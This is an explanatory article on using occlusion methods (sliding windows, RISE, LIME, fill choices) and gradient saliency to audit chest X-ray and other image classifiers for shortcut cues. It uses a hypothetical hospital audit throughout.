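# Occlusion and gradient saliency for auditing image classifiers

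## What an auditor wants to know, and what access the auditor has

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into categories, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights adjusted during training, and nobody can tell from the weights alone which part of an image determined a given answer. Occlusion and gradient saliency are two families of methods for finding out. Occlusion hides part of the image and measures how much the classifier's answer changes. Gradient saliency uses the network's internals to compute how the answer would respond to a slight change in each pixel.

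Suppose a hospital buys a classifier to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. The supplier runs the software on its own servers and does not share the weights. When the hospital uploads an X-ray, it gets back only a probability of pneumonia. The hospital also has several years of past X-rays, with the diagnoses doctors eventually reached. Before using the classifier to guide treatment, the hospital asks an auditor to find out what in the X-ray the probability depends on.

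The case is invented, but arrangements like it are common. *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis* (2023) describes a trial of lung X-ray software from sixteen companies and one research institution. The organisers did not require the participants to reveal their algorithms.

### What goes into a classifier and what comes out

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. Developers usually shrink the image before giving it to the network. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues reduced every X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 positions. The network turns these numbers, layer by layer, into one raw value for each class, called the logit. A logit can be any number, and a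 larger one means stronger support for the class. A last step converts logits into probabilities. When the classes exclude one another, this step is usually the softmax, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a single yes-or-no question, it is the sigmoid, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit. "Score" can mean either the logit or the probability.

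It matters whether the auditor reads the logit or the probability. A fall in the logit from 2 to 0 takes the sigmoid from 0.88 to 0.50, but an equal fall from 6 to 4 takes it only from 0.998 to 0.982. So if hiding part of an image barely changes a very confident answer, the probability scale may be the reason. The hospital's auditor can recover the logit using z = ln(p / (1 − p)), provided the supplier has not rounded the probability too coarsely. An auditor given softmax probabilities can recover only the differences between logits.

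Making one pixel slightly brighter moves the score slightly up or down. The derivative of the score with respect to that pixel is the change in the score divided by the change in the pixel, as the change in the pixel approaches zero. The gradient is the full list of these derivatives, one for each input number. If S(x) is the score of image x, gᵢ is the derivative at pixel i and dᵢ is a small change to that pixel, then S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …, summed over all the pixels. For example, if a pixel's derivative is 0.02, each unit of extra brightness adds about 0.02 to the score. The approximation holds only for small changes, so it is a poor guide to what happens if a whole corner goes black. For someone who has the weights, backpropagation computes every derivative in a single pass, without changing any pixels, by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers.

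### What accuracy leaves out

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of an audit as a systematic assessment of a system against specified criteria. Accuracy on test images is the obvious criterion, but it is a weak one when those images come from the same places as the training images. A classifier can then do well with the help of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to detect.

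Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the NIH Clinical Center. They measured its AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's network, which had contributed no training images. The difference in pneumonia rates between the two training systems partly explains this gap. Doctors had found pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the correct hospital system from the images for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each, helped by a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the field to mark left and right.

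None of that proves that the pneumonia network exploited the hospital of origin, but another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system, which differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When both systems had equal rates of pneumonia, the resulting network had an AUC of 0.739 on those systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on those systems and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but this is the pattern one would expect from a network that had learned to tell hospitals apart. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) reported that COVID-19 classifiers lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems.

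Those models are old, but the best-known shortcut in chest X-rays, the chest drain, persists in newer ones. Doctors insert this tube to treat a collapsed lung, so a visible drain means somebody has already made the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC for collapsed lung of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without, though untreated patients are the ones who need the software. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested newer classifiers trained on images paired with text. All but one did better when a drain was visible, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure that combines precision and recall. This gap only suggests that the classifiers rely on drains, because a lung that needs a drain may also have collapsed further and be easier to spot.

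Averages also hide differences between patients. The audit in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (2026) found that a pneumonia classifier separated sick from healthy patients somewhat better for men than for women, a difference the overall AUC did not show.

Testing by site and by group shows the hospital that something is wrong, but not what. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias*, list the auditor's questions: which shortcut cues the model uses, which groups of images they affect, where in the image they appear, and how they relate to the proper evidence. A drop in AUC at a new site doesn't identify the cues or show where they appear in the image.

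### Attribution maps

An attribution map is an image-sized grid of numbers meant to show how much each part of the input mattered to one output. People usually view it as a heat map laid over the picture. The book chapter *Saliency Maps* explains that occlusion and gradient saliency both produce such maps. The two methods compute the numbers differently.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more to the model's decision than others. If the hospital's auditor obtains a map with a bright patch over the metal token, that map concerns only one X-ray and one score. It doesn't show whether the network responds to the metal, the letter on it or the way the exposure changes near the edge of the film. It also doesn't show whether the dependence is improper. A doctor has to judge that, and for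 a cue like the chest drain the judgement depends on what the hospital wants the score for.

Asking how much the token mattered also assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. If the token and a line of text elsewhere on the film would each give away the hospital on their own, the question has no single right answer. Some shortcuts have no particular location. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 squares, on average about 36 of the squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Race is another such cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted race from medical images where human experts could see no sign of it.

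A map can also be wrong about the classifier. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model uses, and plausibility is how convincing the map is to a person. A map can easily have one without the other. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial classifier that labelled cows on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "no person", but not "cow". A few photographs prove little about that product, but suppose a model recognised cows purely by the grass. An attribution map that highlighted the cow in the pasture photograph would look right and reassure people even though it was false, while an accurate map, which would highlight the grass around the cow, would look like a malfunction.

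Looking harder at the maps will not help, because people find the cow map more reasonable than the grass map. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. Practice is often less strict. *Saliency Maps* tentatively suggests rejecting explanations that obviously make no sense as a first step, but an auditor looking for shortcuts who did this would throw away the grass map. In the 178-centre trial, a committee of physicians inspected 100 results and found 83 acceptable, in part by checking whether the heat map agreed with the visible disease. This is a sensible way to check whether a radiologist can use the output, but it tests plausibility. Researchers have other tests for faithfulness, but these can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, still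 calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

### Levels of access

Which maps an auditor can make depends on what the supplier opens up. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish four kinds of access, following a scheme from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, whose title gives their verdict on the lowest level. Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes everything in both. Outside-the-box access, to documentation and data, stands apart, since a supplier may hand over its training records and no weights, or the reverse. Both works deal mainly with large general-purpose models. For an image classifier the scheme comes out roughly like this:

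| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send images and read scores | Accuracy and AUC on the auditor's own images, by site, scanner or patient group; the change in score after any edit to an image, and so occlusion maps |
| Grey-box | Some internals too, such as the intermediate values (activations) of one layer | Whether X-rays group by hospital or by disease inside the network |
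| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients | Every kind of gradient saliency; the effect of retraining the network or switching parts of it off |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, logs, internal test results | How often a suspected cue accompanies the label in the training data; which sites and patient groups are missing from it |

The line between black-box and grey-box access is not sharp. Casper and colleagues count output probabilities as grey-box access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reserves full access to logits for the white-box level. Those classifications suit a chatbot, whose product is text, but an image classifier's product is the score, so an auditor who can read it has only black-box access. If the supplier had chosen to return only a verdict, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the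 hospital's auditor could still hide parts of the X-ray but would see no effect until the verdict changed.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines the access levels differently. It counts a business that deploys someone else's model as a grey-box investigator, because the business holds the logs and the configuration. By that definition the hospital is a grey-box investigator too. But logs contain no gradients, so for making maps the hospital still has only black-box access.

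A supplier can share gradients without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Suppliers may not agree to this. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition is making AI companies more restrictive about their data and model designs, and outside researchers can often only query the models.

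The hospital can query the classifier and use its own archive. It can also ask the supplier for documents. One of the most useful, which should be easy for the supplier to provide, is a record of the share of pneumonia cases at each site that contributed training images. If one site had 34% and another 1%, the auditor has reason to suspect anything that reveals the site, starting with the token in the corner. Owotogbe and colleagues want a robustness audit to begin from a specific claim, with a stated condition and a threshold for passing. For the hospital, the claim could be that covering the token changes the probability of pneumonia by less than 0.05 on at least 95 of every 100 X-rays, which the auditor can check without access to the model's weights.

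## Occlusion: hiding part of the image and reading the change

The hospital's auditor has reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the metal token in the corner of the X-ray. The auditor can check by painting over the token, uploading the edited X-ray and seeing whether the probability of pneumonia changes. Occlusion repeats that edit across the whole image, so it can also find cues nobody suspected. Versions of occlusion differ in how much of the image they hide at once and how they turn the scores into a map.

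### Sliding-window occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. The network classified photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across each test photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the top prediction became "tennis ball".

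The procedure today runs as follows:

1. Send the untouched image x and record its score, f(x).
2. Place a window of w × w pixels in one corner, replace the pixels under it with the fill, send the edited image and record the new score.
3. Subtract the new score from f(x) to get the drop.
4. Move the window by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until the windows have covered the whole image.
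5. Give each pixel the average drop over all the windows that covered it.

Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability itself and gave no formula. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, write the version with subtraction and averaging, which in plain notation is

Map(j, k) = average of [f(x) − f(x with W filled)] over all windows W that contain pixel (j, k).

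Suppose the pneumonia classifier gives an X-ray a probability of 0.90, which drops to 0.35 when a grey square covers the lower left lung. The drop for that window is 0.55. If the stride equals the window's width, the windows don't overlap, and every pixel under this window gets a score of 0.55. If the stride is half the width, most pixels lie under four windows, and each pixel's score is the average of its windows' drops. A pixel with drops of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0 gets 0.23. On the logit scale, which is safer for comparing X-rays, the drop for the original window is 2.82, from 2.20 to −0.62.

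A negative value means the score rose when the window covered the region. Either the region counted against the class, or the fill resembles the class.

It helps to measure the output directly because the strongest feature inside the network can respond to a different part of the image from the one that most affects the classifier's answer. In another of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, which shows a car, the strongest feature responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's answer was most sensitive to the wheel.

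### Evidence that appears twice

Sliding-window occlusion hides one region at a time, which can make it miss evidence altogether. Take a toy classifier that looks at three patches, a, b and c. Each counts as 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, and the score is min(1, a + b). Patch c is irrelevant. With everything visible the score is 1. Hiding a leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, hiding b also leaves 1, and so does hiding c. The map is therefore zero everywhere, although hiding a and b together takes the score from 1 to 0. (The gradient is no help here either, because the score is flat at that point.)

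*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that occlusion measures what a patch adds when all the other patches are present and ignores every other combination. A score of zero therefore means only that the rest of the image was enough without that patch. The test proposed for the hospital covers only the token, so a classifier that could recognise the hospital from either the token or a line of text would pass while depending heavily on the hospital. To detect this, the auditor also has to cover both in the same image.

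The opposite error occurs when a classifier needs two patches together. Suppose the score is a × b, where a and b are each 1 when their patch is visible and 0 when it is hidden. Hiding either patch lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two drops add up to 2, although the full score was only 1.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many random regions at once. Let I be the image, f the score and M a random mask, with 1 for every pixel it keeps and 0 for every pixel it hides. Multiplying the image by the mask pixel by pixel, written I ⊙ M, turns the hidden pixels black. RISE defines the importance of a pixel λ as the expected score given that the mask keeps it:

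S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

If the masks that keep a pixel tend to leave a high score, the pixel gets a high value. To compute this, write the expectation as a sum over every possible mask m:

S(λ) = Σ f(I ⊙ m) × P[M = m | M(λ) = 1]

By the definition of conditional probability, the last factor is P[M = m and M(λ) = 1] divided by P[M(λ) = 1]. The numerator equals P[M = m] if m keeps the pixel and 0 if m hides it, which is the same as m(λ) × P[M = m]. So

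S(λ) = (1 / P[M(λ) = 1]) × Σ f(I ⊙ m) × m(λ) × P[M = m]

Nobody can try every mask, so RISE draws N of them at random and replaces the sum with a sample average. If p is the probability that a mask keeps a given pixel, then

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N × p)) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ), summed over the N masks.

The auditor multiplies each mask by the score the model gave the image with that mask applied, adds the results and divides by N × p. N is in the thousands, but the calculation doesn't require the model's weights.

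Petsiuk and colleagues build each mask from a 7 × 7 grid, setting each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability. Drawing a separate value for each pixel would give an astronomical number of possible masks, and speckled changes to single pixels can swing a network's score for no good reason. They enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels, so that each cell is 32 pixels wide, with values that change smoothly from one cell to the next. They then cut out a 224 × 224 piece at a random offset, so that the cell boundaries don't always fall in the same places. The enlarged masks contain values between 0 and 1, and a half-dimmed pixel counts half in the sum, so the definition above holds only approximately.

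If each patch is kept with probability 1/2, the eight combinations of visible and hidden patches are equally likely. The toy classifier's score is 1 in all four combinations that keep a, so a gets a RISE value of 1, and so does b. Of the four that keep c, three have a score of 1, and the one that hides both a and b has a score of 0, so c gets 0.75. RISE therefore ranks the two useful patches above the useless one, which the sliding window could not do.

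Patch c has a RISE value of 0.75 even though it does nothing, because a RISE value is an average score, whereas a sliding-window value is a change in score. The average score over all the masks in this example is 0.75, and only the excess over that average is informative. The excess equals (1 − p) times the difference between the average score when the mask keeps the patch and the average when it hides the patch. For a this is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and for c it is zero. An auditor can subtract the average without sending any more images. Plotting software usually stretches a map's colours from its lowest value to its highest, which removes the baseline but also makes a map that runs from 0.748 to 0.752 look as vivid as one that runs from 0.2 to 0.9, so the range should appear beside the map.

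The table compares the two toy classifiers under both methods.

| Score | Patch | Drop when hidden alone | RISE value (average score when kept) | Average score when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | a or b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| min(1, a + b) | c | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a × b | a or b | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a × b | c | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For a and b, the difference between the last two columns is 0.5 in both classifiers, so RISE alone cannot distinguish two patches that duplicate each other from two that work only as a pair. The sliding window can, because it gives 0 for duplicates and 1 for patches that work only as a pair. If a region stands out in a RISE map but has almost no effect when hidden alone, it probably has a duplicate elsewhere in the image, which the auditor can look for by hiding regions in pairs.

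*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes the same criticism of hiding single regions but uses random masks differently, to compute Sobol indices. These split the variation in the score across masks into shares due to each region alone and shares due to regions acting jointly. For min(1, a + b), patch a alone accounts for a third of the variation, b alone for another third, and the two jointly for the rest. Patch c gets exactly zero, with no baseline to subtract.

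Random masks can handle a little duplication, but not many duplicate patches. If k patches are each sufficient on their own, those patches get a RISE value of 1 and an irrelevant patch gets 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1/2 and five such patches, the gap is about 0.03, and sampling error could easily exceed that. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are sometimes noisy for this reason. If a pneumonia classifier could identify the hospital from any of about 36 of the 49 squares in an X-ray, as Zech and colleagues' network could, hiding half the X-ray would still leave about 18 of those squares visible, and the RISE map would show nothing. Keeping only a tenth of the pixels would widen the gap for five duplicates to 0.59, but the classifier's input images would then be nine-tenths black.

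LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method from 2016, also hides random combinations of regions, in this case superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour or texture. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum with one weight per superpixel, that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible. Trials closer to the original image count for more, and a penalty keeps the formula simple. The weights become the map. Without the penalty and with all eight trials counted equally, the best fit to min(1, a + b) is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b. This correctly gives c a weight of zero, but predicts 1.25 for the complete image, whose true score is 1. Petsiuk and colleagues object that superpixels may not follow the regions that matter to the classifier.

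### The objection that an edited image looks strange

All of these methods assume that a drop in the score comes from missing evidence. But a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, needs a complete grid of pixels, so hiding a region means replacing it with something else, such as a grey square. If no training image contained a grey square, the score may fall because the altered image is so unlike the training data. The map will then show evidence in the region that was never there.

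The error from occlusion can be in either direction. When Klotz and colleagues blacked out a rectangle of farmland in an aerial image that a classifier had labelled "agricultural land" with probability 0.90, the probability rose to 0.99. With most of the image black, it was still 0.38.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named the problem missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, either in random order, from most to least relevant, or from least to most relevant. They mainly compared two networks of similar size, the widely used convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-S. For ResNet-50, they painted the removed patches black. A vision transformer of this kind turns each patch into a separate item, labelled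 with its position, and can process a set of any size, so for ViT-S the researchers could leave patches out without replacing them.

With half the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions soon changed even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, and by the time a quarter of the image was black, they were largely unrelated to what the photograph showed. ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction, and when it changed, the new class was usually a related one.

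Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, report ResNet-50 results that are hard to explain by missing evidence alone. They averaged the model's accuracy as they hid more of each image, from nothing hidden to everything hidden. When they removed patches at random, the average was 0.181 with black fill and 0.240 with grey. When they removed the most relevant patches first, it was 0.340 and 0.374. Removing the best evidence first should lower accuracy more than removing patches at random, but it lowered it less. Their explanation is that relevant patches tend to lie next to each other, while randomly scattered black squares look like a crossword.

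Jain and colleagues also tested how the bias affects maps. They made LIME maps of the same images with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed scarcely more than random rankings would. The colours were black, white, and fully saturated red, green, blue and their mixtures, so an auditor choosing between two shades of grey would probably see less disagreement. In a second test, removing the patches ranked highest by ResNet-50's own LIME map changed its answer no more often than removing patches ranked at random. This is weaker evidence against the map, because the test also blacked out patches and so had the same bias.

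These experiments raise the most doubt about LIME, because it hides many small, sharp-edged regions at once. Sliding-window occlusion hides a single compact square, and RISE uses large patches with soft edges, but the farmland image shows that even one rectangle can mislead. Jain and colleagues repeated their measurements with patches of up to 56 × 56 pixels and found that very large ones reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

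More recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond ResNet-50. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) tested 72 image classifiers, including transformers, on pairs of images showing the same object against different backgrounds. Both images in a pair started as the same blur, which cleared either gradually across the whole image or one region at a time. At each stage, the experiment measured the difference between the two images' scores. Both methods started and ended with the same images, but the average difference was about 1.8 times as large when the blur cleared region by region. Most of the increase did not reflect greater use of the background in the finished images. The part of the difference in the same direction as the final difference barely changed, while the part from pairs with almost equal final scores grew more than fourfold. *DECAF* does not establish the cause, and notes that either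 strange-looking images or uncertainty near a decision boundary could produce this pattern.

The paper also ranked the classifiers by their total response to the background. The two versions gave very different orders, with rank correlations of only 0.17 and 0.26 for two sets of pairs (1 would mean the same order). If a hospital were comparing two suppliers, the method of hiding the image could therefore decide which supplier's product looked worse.

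### Choosing a fill

One reply to the objection is to use a neutral fill, but which fill is neutral depends on the images. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. Water looks dark in these images, so filling a region with the image's darkest value makes it look like water. When they filled regions with random noise instead, the network marked them as water regardless of what had been there. Chest X-rays have a similar problem. Air looks dark and infected lung looks pale, so a black square over the lung resembles air and a pale one may resemble pneumonia.

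A plain colour also fails to hide anything that already has that colour. Schlegel and Hänsch cite earlier work showing that such regions can get low values even when they are important. A metal token appears nearly white on an X-ray, so a white fill would barely change it.

The shape of the hidden area can also give the classifier information. Balasubramanian and Feizi hid objects with masks that followed their outlines, then cut the same masks into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners. With the outline masks, ResNet-50 lost less accuracy than it should have on objects with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses, because a black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. For some birds, the mask's colour misled the model, which often classified a prairie grouse covered in black as a "black grouse". The hospital's auditor should cover the token with a plain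 rectangle that leaves no trace of its outline.

Blurring avoids hard edges and unnatural colours, but it leaves some of the evidence in place. Jain and colleagues found that it reduced the bias in ResNet-50 without removing it, and that a person could still roughly identify many fully blurred images. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. Blur therefore tends to understate a region's importance, while black and grey often overstate it. A region that matters even under blur is a strong candidate for real evidence. The farmland image shows that the true value need not lie between the result for blur and the result for black or grey.

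*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) uses a fill with similar properties. It divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and replaces each hidden pixel with the average of its block, which removes fine detail but keeps coarse brightness. This would erase the letter on the hospital's token but leave a broad difference in exposure between two hospitals almost unchanged, so the map would assign little importance to that difference.

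A more realistic approach is to fill the gap with plausible content. Prediction difference analysis, an early method, used patches from the same position in other images, or random values based on the surrounding pixels. A generative model can fill the gap more convincingly. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) goes further and compares the image with a generated counterpart that belongs to a different class. However, the generator may put back what the auditor removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog whose snout is hidden, where the most likely content for the gap is another snout. Similarly, a generator trained on Mount Sinai X-rays could restore the Mount Sinai token.

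For the token, the simplest realistic fill is a matching piece of blank background from another X-ray. The piece should not contain another hospital's token, because the change in the score would then mix the effect of removing one cue with the effect of adding another.

The cleanest solutions need more access than the hospital has. Dropping patches from a transformer changes how the network processes the image, so the supplier would have to offer it as an option. The supplier would also have to offer layer masking, Balasubramanian and Feizi's remedy, which carries the mask through the layers of a convolutional network so that hidden regions have almost no influence on the result. When random patches were hidden, ResNet-50's average accuracy was 0.577 with layer masking and 0.240 with grey. An auditor with black-box access still benefits if the supplier uses a transformer. Jain and colleagues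 found that ViT-S showed much less bias than ResNet-50 even when they painted its patches black, though dropping them worked better.

How the classifier was trained also matters. Some developers grey out parts of their training images to make a network more robust, and Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way handled grey patches far better. The hospital can ask the supplier whether it did this and with what colour. Retraining the classifier on masked images for the audit also reduces the bias, as Jain and colleagues showed, but the audit would then test a different classifier from the one the hospital is buying.

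Whatever the supplier answers, the auditor can repeat the map with several fills, such as black, mid-grey, blur and background from another X-ray. If a region scores highly only with the black fill, the black square is probably responsible. Agreement between the maps is more reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because they can all be wrong. The auditor can also cover the same corner on X-rays that have no token there. If the probability falls just as much, the token is not the cause.

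Schlegel and Hänsch also describe a reliability score that Bluecher and colleagues proposed in 2024. It measures how confident the classifier remains in its original class after the edit. The reasoning is that strange-looking edits make the classifier lose confidence. But a fill that hides nothing would also score well, as would a generator that repaints the snout, so the score should not determine the choice of fill on its own.

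The choice of fill also affects comparisons between kinds of network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied the deletion test to classifiers of defects on silicon wafers. The test removes pixels in the order a map ranks them and tracks the classifier's score, and a lower result is better. For maps from a small vision transformer, the result was 0.221 with removed pixels set to zero, the value of the empty background, and 0.693 with them blurred. The same change moved a second transformer from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. Zero is a sensible fill for these sparse images, but the paper still recommends stating the fill in the audit protocol.

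### Window size and the finest detail a map can show

If windows do not overlap, the map has one number for each square of w × w pixels and shows nothing smaller. Overlapping windows make the map look smoother, but they add less detail than it appears. Suppose the score falls by D only when the window covers a one-pixel cue. Of all the windows that cover a pixel d pixels to one side of the cue, a fraction 1 − d/w also cover the cue. Averaging the score drops over those windows gives that pixel a value of D × (1 − d/w). With a 32-pixel window, a pixel 16 pixels away gets half the cue's value, and the cue appears as a blob 63 pixels wide. RISE has much the same limit, since its cells are 32 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide.

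Smaller windows show more detail but hide less evidence. Schlegel and Hänsch used windows of 8, 32 and 128 pixels on radar images 512 pixels wide, and found that smaller windows gave smaller values. Raw values from maps made with different window sizes therefore cannot be compared. If the hospital's supplier rounds probabilities to two decimals, a real drop of 0.004 may not show up. Small windows also work poorly when the image contains duplicate evidence. If pneumonia has spread through a whole lung, hiding a small piece leaves plenty of diseased lung in view, and the score may hardly move. Klotz and colleagues describe this difficulty for land cover, where one class can fill most of the image.

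A large window can cover several things at once, and its single value does not show which of them mattered. In the flood images, a big square over a narrow branch of a river also covered the land on both sides. Superpixels that followed the river separated the two better. A large window over the token in the corner of an X-ray would also hide part of the patient's shoulder.

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) varied each stage of RISE, including how it divides the image and how it calculates importance from the scores. The way the image was divided and smoothed affected the quality of the maps more than the method of calculation did. An occlusion map is therefore hard to interpret without its window size and stride.

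An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut does not know how large it is, so one window size is rarely enough. Halving the width of non-overlapping windows quadruples their number, so very small windows take a lot of computation. An auditor can reduce this by starting with large squares and subdividing only the promising ones. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* uses a search of this kind for images far larger than the classifier's normal input. An auditor doing it by hand may find that a large square produces a big drop although none of its quarters does so alone, as happens with the toy classifier when a and b lie in different quarters. Discarding the square would lose the evidence, so the next step is to hide its quarters in pairs.

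## Gradient saliency: how the score responds to each pixel

If the supplier agrees to give the hospital's auditor the pneumonia classifier's weights, the auditor can use backpropagation to compute the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel, without editing the X-ray. Maps made from these derivatives measure something different from occlusion maps, so a region can stand out on one kind of map and be blank on the other.

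### The plain gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score is S(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Here the size of the weight wᵢ shows how strongly pixel i affects the score. For a deep network, the derivatives at one particular image take the place of the weights, and the map displays them:

1. Run the image through the network and pick the logit of one class (the forward pass).
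2. Work back through the layers to get the derivative of that logit with respect to every input number (the backward pass).
3. Drop the signs. For a colour image, keep the largest of the three values at each pixel.

Most image networks contain ReLU units, which output max(0, z), keeping positive values and replacing negative ones with zero. As *Saliency Maps* explains, the backward pass lets the derivative through each ReLU unit whose input z was positive for this image and sets it to zero at the rest.

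Simonyan and colleagues use the gradient of the logit rather than the probability, which avoids two problems. With a softmax, the derivative of a class's probability also depends on the derivatives of all the other logits, so a pixel can appear salient only because it affects a rival class. With the hospital's single yes-or-no output, the chain rule makes the derivative of the probability p equal to p(1 − p) times the derivative of the logit. That factor is the same for every pixel in an X-ray, so it doesn't change the pattern, but it falls from 0.09 at a probability of 0.90 to 0.002 at 0.998, which makes maps of different X-rays hard to compare.

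Dropping the signs hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that ImageNet maps looked clearer without signs, perhaps because an object such as a ball can be darker or lighter than its background. The signs were useful for handwritten digits, which are always white in their data. Brightness also has a fairly consistent meaning in an X-ray, so the auditor has some reason to keep the signs.

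### A slight change and a removal

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, whereas occlusion measures the effect of removing the pixel's content. If the metal token is clearer than the network needs to recognise it, dimming the metal slightly barely changes the score, so the derivatives there are close to zero, even though painting over the token might halve the probability. On an X-ray with no token, covering the black corner with a black square changes nothing, but the derivatives there may be large if a trace of metal would raise the score.

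Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the distinction with a formula for an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more in the second investment. But if the investor puts 20,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 21,000 dollars to the total and the second only 10,000. Multiplying each derivative by the amount invested gives these contributions.

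Applying the same multiplication to an image is called gradient times input. For a linear classifier, it gives exactly the same values as occluding one pixel at a time with zero. The derivative at pixel i is wᵢ, so gradient times input gives wᵢxᵢ. Setting pixel i to zero removes only the term wᵢxᵢ from the sum, so the score also drops by wᵢxᵢ. The drop for a whole window is the sum of the products inside it.

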